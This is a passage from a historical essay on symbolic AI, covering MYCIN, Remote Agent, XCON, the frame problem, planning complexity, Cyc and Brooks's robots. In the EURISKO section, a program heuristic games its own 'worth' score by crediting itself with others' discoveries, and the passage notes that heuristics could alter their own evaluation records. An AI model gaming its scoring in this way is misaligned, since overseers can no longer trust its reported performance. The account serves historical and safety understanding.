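| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
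| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of eighty, too few to show that it was better, but it clearly performed at the specialists' level. It also avoided prescribing too many drugs. Neither MYCIN nor the doctors who treated the patients missed a treatable cause, but the doctors prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

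Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases their main limitation. The trial also did not test whether MYCIN would help patients when busy doctors entered the information themselves. In three cases, no more than half of the raters approved of MYCIN's choice of penicillin. Those who objected generally wanted a second drug or a different combination until the laboratory had identified the organism. The raters split evenly on one of these cases, so the experts did not agree on a single right answer for checking the program.

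### The reasons behind the rules

Clancey found that MYCIN's rules omitted much of what a teacher has to explain. He had built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on the assumption that the rules contained what specialists know and so would be useful for teaching students.

One rule prevented MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, since stained teeth are better than death from an infection. MYCIN could not make that judgement, and a doctor who asked WHY would see only the rule.

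Another rule about meningitis requires the patient to be over seventeen and an alcoholic. The rule's author added the age condition to keep MYCIN from asking whether a young child drinks, not as medical evidence. In the notation, it looks the same as the other conditions. According to Clancey, the certainty factors also combine how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider that diagnosis when choosing a treatment.

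The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It therefore often asked about one risk factor before another because someone had entered that rule first.

These omissions made the rules harder to change. Clancey noted in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan had wanted a simple, uniform notation that would be easy to modify. But the uniformity hid the different purposes of the conditions. To reorganise MYCIN's knowledge for a successor, NEOMYCIN, Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their rules were for. Someone who couldn't consult them could have read every rule without knowing which changes were safe.

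When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. Experienced people seem to use many such shortcuts without going through the reasons, but they can sometimes return to the underlying mechanism when a case is strange. For example, when a type of fungal meningitis appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area, people could work out that unusual winds had carried the organism from the San Joaquin Valley. MYCIN couldn't have reached that conclusion because it had no model of how infections spread.

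### What a readable name proves

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about the names in their programs. He argued that a programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed that it understands, which is what he needs to prove. He suggested calling it G0034 and then seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands. He thought that even the name "General Problem Solver" had caused needless excitement, and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

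If a programmer replaced NEISSERIA with G0034 everywhere in MYCIN, the program would reach the same conclusions. A doctor who reads "E. coli" thinks of a bacterium, but Clancey found that MYCIN's knowledge base never stated that E. coli is one, so the doctor was supplying that meaning. Clancey had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but more than a decade later he decided that it only represented what certain doctors knew.

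McDermott's argument shows that we can't infer from a familiar word in a program's rules that the program understands it as a person would. The rules are still useful to a reader. If "Neisseria" is replaced with G0034, someone can still trace that symbol through the rules to learn which findings lead to it and which drugs follow from it. Tracing the symbol takes more work than reading a familiar name, but unlike the name, it shows the reader what the program will do.

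A score in a symbolic system could be as misleading as a name. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, created new heuristics and gave each one a "worth". When a heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery, its worth rose and EURISKO used it more. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported that one new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, although he could not see what it was contributing. He monitored it and found that whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

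Lenat could find the trick because the heuristic was readable, so tracing did succeed here. But he had to watch the heuristic at work first, and the number meant to show its value was wrong. The deeper problem was that EURISKO's heuristics could change any part of the program, including the records used to judge them, so they could have interfered with an ordinary safeguard too. Lenat solved this by putting a small amount of code where the heuristics couldn't modify it.

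### Checking a spacecraft's software before flight

In May 1999, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe launched seven months earlier. Ground staff normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. With Remote Agent, the operators specified goals for a given period, and the software decided how to achieve them (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*).

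Remote Agent's planner turned these goals into a schedule that respected the spacecraft's constraints. The executive broke each scheduled activity into commands, sent them, and monitored the results. The third main part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing the commands with the sensor readings and using a model of the spacecraft to infer each component's state. It then recommended repairs. If the executive could not carry out or repair a plan, it put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner.

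The engineers simulated several faults to test this arrangement. In one, a camera's switch was stuck on, so the plan to turn the camera off failed and the planner had to make a new plan that left the camera on. In another, a thruster was stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters. Remote Agent also distinguished broken equipment from a broken sensor, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a press release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission.

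Defined interfaces made Remote Agent easier to test and contain. It exchanged the same kinds of message with a cheap simulator as with the spacecraft, so Nayak and colleagues could run many tests on simulators and rely on much of what they learned. On one of the more realistic test systems, they managed only ten tests in four weeks. Remote Agent communicated with the spacecraft's other software only through a single manager program, which ground controllers could use to shut Remote Agent off. Nayak and colleagues considered this important in persuading the mission's managers to allow the experiment.

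A model checker checks every state that a simplified version of a program can reach for violations of a stated requirement, whereas testing covers only the situations that someone tries. If it finds a violation, it produces the sequence of steps that leads there. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how a NASA group applied the SPIN model checker to part of the executive in April and May 1997.

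This part prevented tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needed the camera on, for example, had to "lock" that condition so no other task could turn the camera off. The group checked two requirements. Every task had to release its locks before it ended, and if a locked condition unexpectedly failed on the spacecraft, the software had to stop every task that relied on it. SPIN revealed five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and one only made some code run twice.

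One of the errors was in a small program that slept until something changed and then checked the locks. It could fail like this:

1. The program checks the locks and finds nothing wrong.
2. It checks whether anything has changed in the meantime. Nothing has, so it is about to go to sleep.
3. At that moment a condition fails, and the software sends a signal to wake the program.
4. The program isn't asleep yet, so the signal has no effect. It then goes to sleep and misses the failure.

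The group recommended combining the check and the decision to sleep into a single step that nothing could interrupt. Remote Agent's programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors any other way.

Two years later, the same kind of error occurred in flight, in code that the group had not checked. Remote Agent took control on the morning of May 17 and ran well for about twenty hours. The first sign of trouble was its failure to shut down the ion engine on time, according to a JPL statement in Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999). Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, which programmers call a deadlock. The deadlock depended on very precise timing and had never appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight test system.

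The team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon. On Friday, a new six-hour run completed the remaining 30 per cent of the experiment's objectives. The engineers had written a correction, but it was not sent because it had received little testing and the error was very unlikely to recur. Separately, Havelund and colleagues looked for the error without contact with the people debugging it. They found a suspicious section by reading the code, then used a newer model checker to demonstrate the deadlock.

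Remote Agent thus did well on tracing faults but only partly succeeded on verification. The 1997 check covered about 3,000 lines of code, which the group reduced to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks. Checking it took about a week, and each run lasted at most twenty seconds. Because the group simplified the code informally, the model could have left out errors in the real program. The check also did not establish that the planner's goals were sensible or that Livingstone's model of the spacecraft was accurate.

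Model checking also depended little on features specific to symbolic AI, and people can use it on ordinary software that runs several processes at once. It worked here because people had written fairly small code with clear states and could say exactly what it must never do.

### When the rules numbered thousands

The clearest example of the problems with changing a symbolic system is XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure orders for its computers. John McDermott (not Drew McDermott) of Carnegie Mellon University created it in the late 1970s under the name R1. Given a customer's order, it identified missing components and worked out how to arrange everything in the cabinets. It went into use in 1980 with fewer than 800 rules.

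Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly sixty a week. Much of this work was unavoidable because DEC kept introducing new products, and any configuration program would have needed to keep up with them.

Interactions between rules made XCON harder to change. When several rules applied at once, XCON often chose the one with the most specific conditions. A programmer who added a rule for a new type of cabinet could therefore stop an older rule from running without editing the older rule. The effect of each rule depended on which others were present, even though the rules looked like separate modules.

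DEC's developers responded by rewriting XCON in a new language, RIME, whose name stands for "R1's implicit made explicit". RIME required programmers to state which part of the task a rule belonged to and how the program should choose between alternatives. Clancey had already used much the same remedy in NEOMYCIN, which was built for a different field and had far fewer rules.

A larger collection of rules therefore made the effect of changing a rule harder to predict, but a single rule was as easy to read among 6,200 as among a few hundred. People could trace faults well in both MYCIN and Remote Agent. They could change one part alone where the designers had built a real boundary, as between EMYCIN's reasoning program and its rules, or between Remote Agent and the spacecraft's other software. This worked badly inside a large collection of rules, and even changing MYCIN's rules required help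 from the people who had written them. These cases may make the approach look better than it was, because Bryson points out that lessons about design can remain in unpublished records of failed projects. Verification in the strict sense succeeded at the smallest scale, for two requirements on a few thousand lines of code.

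## Why did symbolic systems fail outside prepared settings?

MYCIN and Remote Agent worked partly because people had settled in advance what the program would face. A doctor examined the patient and typed the findings into MYCIN, and engineers had designed every switch on the spacecraft that Remote Agent controlled. Shakey's builders even painted the blocks. In an ordinary kitchen or street, which nobody had prepared this way, programs that reasoned with written symbols had trouble keeping track of what an action changes, searching through possible plans, getting enough knowledge, and turning sensor readings into symbols. Researchers later solved some of these problems, but not all.

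### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They were trying to prove in logic that someone can start a conversation by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof failed because their premises didn't rule out the person losing the telephone while looking up the number. They had to add a statement that the person still had the telephone, and longer sequences of actions would need many more statements like it.

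Suppose a household robot has 8 actions and a world model with 20 facts that can change. For each action, the programmers may have to state which facts it leaves unchanged, for example that opening a window doesn't move the car. If every action changes two facts, that takes 8 × 18 = 144 statements, and each new fact may require up to eight more.

Deductive logic needs statements about what each action leaves unchanged because it yields only what the premises guarantee. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, one rule gives the effect of painting an object and another gives the effect of moving it. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour.

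The STRIPS assumption made these statements unnecessary for Shakey's planner, but Nilsson and Fikes did this by using a special procedure outside the logic to update the model. Logicians wanted to express the same assumption as a premise. This is difficult in classical logic because the rule "things stay as they are" has endless exceptions, and learning of an exception should remove a conclusion, which adding a premise never does.

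McCarthy and others invented logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion, but these could go wrong in simple cases. In an example that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. A program that looks for the story with the fewest exceptions to "things stay as they are" should conclude that Fred dies, but it also finds a story with equally few exceptions in which the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives.

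Ray Reiter, a logician at the University of Toronto, published a neater solution in 1991. He wrote one rule for each fact, covering all actions at once:

fact F is true after action a ↔ a makes F true, or (F was true before and a does not make F false)

An object is therefore blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action did not paint it another colour. Moving an object does not paint it, so the object in the garden is still blue. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) explains that this approach takes one rule per fact, plus one rule per action stating when that action is possible. The robot needs 20 + 8 = 28 rules, plus some statements that actions with different names are different actions. Stating what each action leaves unchanged would instead take 2 × 8 × 20 = 320 statements by Soutchanski's count, which includes separate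 statements for "stays true" and "stays false".

Soutchanski adds that the method solves the frame problem only "sometimes". In its basic form, it covers actions that happen instantly, one at a time, and with a single definite outcome. It also requires programmers to work out every indirect effect beforehand. Within these limits, and with later extensions, researchers now regard the logical problem as more or less solved.

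### The spoon in the cup

Reiter's rules are correct only if someone has thought of every way a fact can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea. The robot updates the cup's position and leaves the rest of its model alone. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon is still in the cupboard according to the model. The robot could avoid this error by rechecking everything in its model, but a machine with anything like a person's knowledge would then have to check an enormous number of facts whenever it moved an arm.

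Which facts a robot needs to check after an action depends on its task. When a cup is taken off a shelf, a robot making tea needs to know that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to know that part of the shelf is now bare. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the task would not help, because picking out the relevant features of the situation requires a wider context, and recognising that context requires further rules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything a person knows could turn out to bear on what an action changes, so nobody can list the relevant facts in advance.

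Drew McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences, so a robot only has to do about as well as they do. This is a good answer for an engineer building a machine for one job, who can decide which consequences to ignore. Fodor objected that it doesn't explain how a more general machine should decide. Fast retrieval doesn't solve this problem either. A search engine can find in a fraction of a second every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", but someone has to realise that they are worth looking up.

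The qualification problem is similar, but concerns the conditions for an action instead of its effects. In McCarthy's advice taker, a traveller could drive to the airport if he was at the car. A real car also needs fuel, a charged battery and, in McCarthy's well-known example, an exhaust pipe with no potato in it. It is easy to write that a robot can move a block to the table only if nothing is on top of the block. The converse, that it can move any block with nothing on top, is false if someone has glued the block down. Soutchanski deals with this by ignoring "minor" qualifications and treating the listed conditions as complete.

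A more practical response is to assume that things are normal and watch for failure, as Shakey's executive did. This works when failures are easy to notice and recover from. A robot can take another route if it finds a door closed, but it can't return to its earlier state if it discovers a crack in the cup while pouring boiling water.

### How plans multiply

A planner with a complete and correct model still has to find a plan. If the household robot can take any of its eight actions at each step, every further step multiplies the number of possible sequences by eight, and there are about a billion billion sequences of 20 steps. A planner can save work by dropping any sequence that returns to a situation it has already considered. But 20 facts, each true or false, allow about a million situations, and every additional fact doubles that number. With 100 facts, there are more than 10³⁰ situations.

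Even a cleverer method probably cannot always avoid most of this work. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete in a simplified version of Shakey's planning language, with a fixed list of facts and no variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

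Part of Bylander's proof shows why planning needs little memory. If 20 true-or-false facts describe each situation, a plan never needs more than about a million steps, because a longer one would repeat a situation. To find out whether such a plan exists, a program can try every possible halfway situation, checking whether it can be reached from the start within half a million steps and whether the goal can be reached from it within half a million more. The program splits each half in the same way until only single steps remain, after about twenty splits. It has to remember only about twenty halfway situations at a time, but trying all the combinations could take impractically long.

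Bylander translated each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a planning operator. Planning problems can therefore encode any computation that needs only moderate memory.

Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. Shakey's BLOCK operator had five preconditions. With one precondition and one effect, the exact difficulty is still unknown. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for problems of this kind whose shortest solution is as long as possible. With six facts, which allow 64 situations, the longest of these solutions takes 39 actions. Confirming that took a computer about two weeks.

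Bylander wrote that such results were "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", meaning planners intended to work on any subject. However, the results concern the worst case. To rearrange stacks of blocks, for example, one can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. This plan may be longer than necessary, but it is easy to find.

Later planners did well by exploiting this kind of structure. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes FF, a planner that estimates how far each situation is from the goal by solving an easier problem. The easier problem ignores the actions' delete lists, so no action ever makes a fact false. A robot that has picked up a key then has it forever, and one that has walked through a door is in both rooms at once. Because facts only accumulate, FF can quickly find some plan for the easier problem, and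 it uses the number of actions in that plan as its estimate.

An earlier planner, HSP, ignored delete lists too, but it estimated the number of actions for each goal separately and added the estimates. If a robot has to fetch a key and open two doors with it, HSP counts fetching the key twice and gets four actions. FF constructs an actual plan, in which the robot fetches the key once for both doors, and gets the right answer, three. It then moves to situations with lower estimates, and if this leads to a dead end, it starts again with a slower, systematic search.

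FF outperformed the other fully automatic planners at an international competition in 2000. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) reports that planners based on this technique solved far larger problems than earlier general-purpose planners, and *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes another planner that reuses FF's estimate. However, Hoffmann and Nebel had tuned FF on many of the standard test domains, and they point out that in almost all of these a program can in principle find some plan quickly. FF's success therefore shows that many problems people had devised were easier than the worst case.

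A more recent and harder test, in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), used 360 new tasks in eight domains, including block-stacking tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of over a thousand steps. Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner, solved 234 of them with a single processor core and a limit of 30 minutes each. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 but used far more computing power. Its plans were not guaranteed to be valid, so the researchers checked each one with a separate program. Specialised planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

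Search therefore took a lot of computation, but that alone doesn't explain why symbolic systems failed outside prepared settings. These competition tasks come with every fact and operator already written out, but outside a competition somebody has to supply them.

### Writing down what people know

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped build DENDRAL, a program for identifying chemical compounds, argued in the 1970s that a program's power comes far more from its knowledge than from its method of reasoning. He called getting that knowledge into the program the bottleneck. Every rule took up the time of two highly trained people, because an engineer had to interview a specialist, write the rules, run the program on some cases, and take the mistakes back to the specialist.

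Much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't state it, so more interviews would not have brought out everything. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes him upright. Most cyclists could not tell an interviewer this. MYCIN's doctors had similar trouble when Clancey's team asked them to justify rules they followed every day.

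One way around the bottleneck was to derive rules from examples. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set with the help of a plant pathologist, and a program produced the other from several hundred diagnosed plants. On new cases, the program's rules gave the right diagnosis 97.6 per cent of the time and the pathologist's rules 71.8 per cent. People could read the program's rules, so the method avoided the interviews without giving up symbols. But people still had to choose which features of a plant to record and then examine each plant for them.

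Douglas Lenat, who had built EURISKO, chose to write the knowledge down. In 1984 he started Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He aimed to record what an encyclopedia leaves out because every reader already knows it, such as that people stop buying things after they die, or that one should carry a glass of milk the right way up. He expected that after enough of this work, Cyc would understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading.

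According to Lenat, Cyc had taken about a hundred person-years of work by 1995 and contained roughly a million hand-written statements. The project became a company, Cycorp, and by Lenat's death in 2023 Cyc had grown to tens of millions of statements.

Cyc's designers faced several of the difficulties described above. A statement can be true in one context and false in another. For example, Dracula is a vampire in the novel, but vampires do not exist. To represent contexts explicitly, Cyc groups its statements into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions. General-purpose deduction over so many statements was very slow, so the programmers added more than a thousand specialised reasoning procedures.

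Cyc had practical uses. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, it helped medical researchers turn English questions into searches for suitable patients. In a 2023 paper, Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus defended Cyc, arguing that language models lack its ability to reason through many steps and show each statement it relied on. They proposed combining it with language models to make those models more trustworthy.

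The defence is reasonable, but it describes a useful reasoning tool, whereas the original aim was a program that would learn for itself. After almost forty years, people were still entering knowledge. Outsiders also found Cyc hard to assess, since Cycorp kept most of it private and published few systematic evaluations. Tens of millions of statements were not enough to bring about the change Lenat expected, though this does not prove that common sense cannot be written down.

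### From sensor readings to symbols

Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that a program can't get the meaning of its symbols from other symbols alone. He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never reaches a meaning.

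Harnad proposed tying some basic symbols to the senses and building the rest from them. A system that has learned to pick out horses and stripes by sight could use the description "a horse with stripes" to recognise its first zebra. He suggested a hybrid system that would use neural networks to learn the basic categories and symbols to combine them.

Shakey's symbols were linked to the objects they stood for, but only in a limited way. One of the robot's vision routines created the symbol BOX3 from a camera image, and Shakey could then push the box. A defender of symbolic AI can fairly say that BOX3 designated the box by Newell and Simon's definition. But the routines classified anything that matched a certain outline as a box, and nearly everything in the room with that outline was one.

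For an engineer, errors in the link between symbols and the world matter more than what the symbols mean. A planner that receives only the statement "the cup is on the shelf" has no information about its reliability, such as whether the camera had a clear view. If a plan depends on 20 facts, each 99 per cent likely to be correct, and the errors are independent, all 20 will be correct 82 per cent of the time. If each fact is 95 per cent likely to be correct, that falls to 36 per cent. Computer vision was far from reliable. The roboticist Hans Moravec later remarked that it was harder to give computers a toddler's perception and movement than to make them perform well on adult tests of reasoning.

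One remedy is to pass the planner probabilities instead of plain statements, so that it can decide whether to act or to look again. The planner then has to consider many possible situations at each step instead of one, which makes the search longer. Shakey used this approach in a limited way by keeping an estimate of the error in its position, and later robots used it much more thoroughly.

### Dreyfus on skill

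Hubert Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common cause. He set out his criticism in *Alchemy and AI* (1965), a RAND Corporation paper, and the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He and his brother Stuart developed an account of skill in *Mind over Machine* (1986).

Dreyfus argued that rules are mostly for beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has given. With practice he responds to the sound of the engine, the hill and the traffic, and eventually he changes gear without thinking. In Dreyfus's view, an expert sees a situation as similar to others he has been in and responds to that, rather than applying a longer list of memorised rules. His response also depends on bodily habits, purposes and culture that nobody has written down. If an engineer asks for his rules, the expert goes back to the ones he learned as a beginner. A program made from those rules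 will perform like a competent beginner, and Dreyfus thought that more interviews wouldn't change this.

Defenders of symbolic AI pointed out that people may follow rules without being aware of them. Soar's stored rules, for example, replace slow reasoning with a single step, which might look like intuition to an observer. The fact that experts can't report any rules is therefore weak evidence that they have none, but it isn't evidence that they have them either, so it doesn't settle the question.

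McCarthy's objection to Haugeland is stronger here, because a machine might do the same tasks by rules even if people don't. Chess is evidence for this. Dreyfus had mocked the chess programs of the early 1960s, and in 1967 he lost a game to a newer program, Mac Hack. He protested that he had never said a computer could not play chess. But he had argued that good players notice promising areas of the board without counting out moves, and that programs lacked this ability. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second.

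Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, since it took forty. But his own broader forecast was wrong. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he listed translation between languages and the recognition of varied, distorted patterns among the tasks that digital computers could not handle. They now do both routinely, with neural networks. His case against hand-written rules for these tasks has held up well, but his claim covered digital computers in general.

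### Hand-written or modular?

The knowledge bottleneck came from writing knowledge down by hand. Michalski and Chilausky removed much of it for soybean diseases while keeping the rules separate and readable. The spoon in the cup and the potato in the exhaust pipe are partly the same problem, because someone has to think of each case before writing it down. A model learned from thousands of kitchen recordings might include spoons in cups without anyone mentioning them, though it could still miss something as rare as the potato.

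The computation that search requires has little to do with hand-written knowledge or modularity. Bylander's result is about the planning problem itself, so it applies whether people wrote the operators or a program learned them, and whether or not the planner is a separate part. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a single network, also needs more computation for harder problems. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with random strings, the model wrote out much more reasoning before answering and solved 231 tasks instead of 245.

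Modularity makes the planner depend on whatever perception reports. Weak hand-written vision caused many of the mistakes, and learned perception later made them rarer. But if a learned vision module reports only "the cup is on the shelf", the planner still can't account for a crack in the cup. Whoever designs an interface decides in advance which information will be relevant, and Fodor argues that nobody can do this for general intelligence. Designers can enrich the interface with probabilities, more detail, or a way for the planner to trigger another observation. Each addition makes the planner depend more on how perception works, so it becomes harder to replace either module without changing the other.

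## Was the division into perception, planning and action itself the mistake?

Between 1986 and 1991, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that researchers had divided intelligence into the wrong parts, and he built a series of robots that had no planner and no central world model. One alternative was to repair symbolic robots by passing richer information from perception to the planner.

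### Everything through one model

In a sense-plan-act robot, whatever the sensors detect has to enter the world model before it can affect what the robot does. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, reviewed three robots of this kind: Shakey, the Stanford Cart, and the French robot Hilare. All three were extremely slow, even though they could use the most powerful off-board computers available and worked in surroundings that people had at least partly prepared. Most of the computing time went into perception and building the model, and relatively little into planning.

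A model that takes a long time to build can be out of date before the robot uses it. Nothing around the Cart moved except the shadows, which shifted with the sun during its long runs. Even that caused errors in its estimate of its own position and made it fail.

Brooks's best evidence came from a project he did not run, an effort funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in the early 1980s to build a vehicle that would drive itself along a paved road in daylight. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road from camera images and plan a path through it, but the models were sometimes absurdly wrong. Teams at the company Martin Marietta and at Carnegie Mellon University then dropped the three-dimensional model. Their programs found the road in the image and steered to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully. This is good evidence that following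 a road doesn't require a full world model, but weaker evidence against dividing a system into separate parts, since finding the road and steering along it were still different jobs.

Brooks also objected that the division let researchers avoid the hardest work. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) illustrates this with a standard puzzle in which a monkey has to use a box to reach some bananas. The planner receives a description of the boxes, the bananas and what is above what. Whoever wrote it had already decided that the position of the bananas matters and their colour does not. If the monkey had to decide whether the bananas were rotten, it would need a different description. Planning researchers assumed that their colleagues in computer vision would one day supply such descriptions automatically, and even Shakey's team had at first hoped to leave vision to others. Brooks complained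 in *Intelligence without Representation*, in a passage reprinted in a historical review, that these ready-made descriptions left "little for the AI programs to do but search".

### What evolution did first

Brooks argued from the timeline of evolution that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and survive. By his figures, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago.

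Hans Moravec, who had worked on the Cart, made a similar argument in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and the reverse, which researchers now call Moravec's paradox. Computers were already beating some people at chess when Shakey still needed painted blocks. Moravec argued that evolution had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how much is involved, while abstract reasoning is recent and people find it difficult because they are not very good at it.

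The observation described the robots of the time well, but the evolutionary explanation is weaker. Evolution has no goals, so the time it took to produce reasoning is weak evidence of how hard reasoning is to build. Brooks considered the possibility that symbols were the key invention, since progress sped up once they existed, and that engineers could therefore start with them. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own, but a comparison of 1980s robots is not evidence about what is possible.

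### Allen meets an obstacle

Brooks divided his robots by activity. Each layer of the program connected sensors to motors and produced some behaviour by itself, and a higher layer could override the ones below it. He called this design the subsumption architecture. His first robot, Allen, measured distances with sonar and tracked its own movement by odometry, which means measuring how far its wheels had turned. The version he described in 1986 had three layers:

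1. **Avoid.** Every sonar echo counts as a push away from the object that caused it. The push weakens with the square of the distance, so an object twice as close pushes four times as hard. The robot adds up the pushes and moves in the resulting direction if the total is strong enough. A separate reflex stops it if something is right in front of it while it is moving forward. With only this layer, Allen sits in the middle of a room and moves away from anyone who approaches.
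2. **Wander.** About every ten seconds, this layer picks a random direction and adds it to the pushes from the first layer. The sum replaces the first layer's own command to the motors.
3. **Explore.** This layer uses the sonar to look for a distant place and heads towards it. Its chosen direction replaces the random one.

Suppose Allen is crossing a room, and the explore layer's command is to move 3 units straight ahead. Someone steps in front of the robot, slightly to its left, and the echoes add a push of 2 units back and 2 to the right. The sum is 1 unit forward and 2 to the right, so Allen veers around the person. As Allen passes, the push fades and the robot turns back towards its destination. The explore layer receives no report of the person. It detects from odometry that the robot has not moved as commanded, and sends a corrected direction. If the person steps directly into Allen's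 path, the reflex stops the robot regardless of the explore layer's command.

Brooks used "suppression" to mean a higher layer replacing a lower layer's messages with its own. In the form he described in 1990, each message from the higher layer replaces the lower layer's messages for two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots. The higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the robot returns to the lower layer's simpler behaviour.

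Shakey handled a similar surprise by taking a picture, adding BOX3 to its model and finding another route. Allen never represented the person as an object. Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and includes every detail, but the robot has to sense it often enough and in the right way.

Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans. The modules that produced its behaviour sent each other no messages. The part that found cans drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, and the arm started searching when its own sensors showed that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it.

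### Where is the goal?

Brooks wrote that Allen's top layer selected a goal, but this goal was a direction that one layer calculated and sent down a wire. The other layers had no record of its purpose. In another passage reprinted in *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks rejected explicit goals inside the machine, although he accepted partial models of the world. An engineer would have had to design a new layer to make Allen block a door, whereas Shakey's experimenter only had to type a sentence to give it the same task.

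Toto, one of Brooks's later robots, gave its user more control. As it moved, it recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors and assigned a small program to each. It linked the programs for neighbouring landmarks, and together they formed a map. When the user chose a destination on a panel of buttons, a signal spread through the links from that landmark's program and guided the robot there. The user could choose where Toto went but could not give it a different kind of task.

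These robots had no central goal, planner or world model, but people designed all their behaviours by hand. Brooks described his work as "completely unrelated" to neural networks and listed automating the construction of behaviours among the problems still to solve. The robots were also modular, since each layer had its own job and could work without the layers above it. Abandoning the classical division therefore did not require learning or an undivided system.

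This kind of modularity made it easier to add new abilities than to change the lower layers. Brooks reported that his team gave his six-legged robot, Genghis, each new ability by adding circuits, without altering the ones they had already tested. But Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had experimented with the design, as complaining that it was "not sufficiently modular". Higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle could mean redesigning the whole controller. Hartley and Pipitone also found that a lower layer sometimes needed to override a higher one.

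Brooks said that debugging his robots had not been very difficult, because people could see at a glance what a robot was doing. But he acknowledged that it is sometimes hard to trace an action to one event or place in such a system.

### What needs concepts

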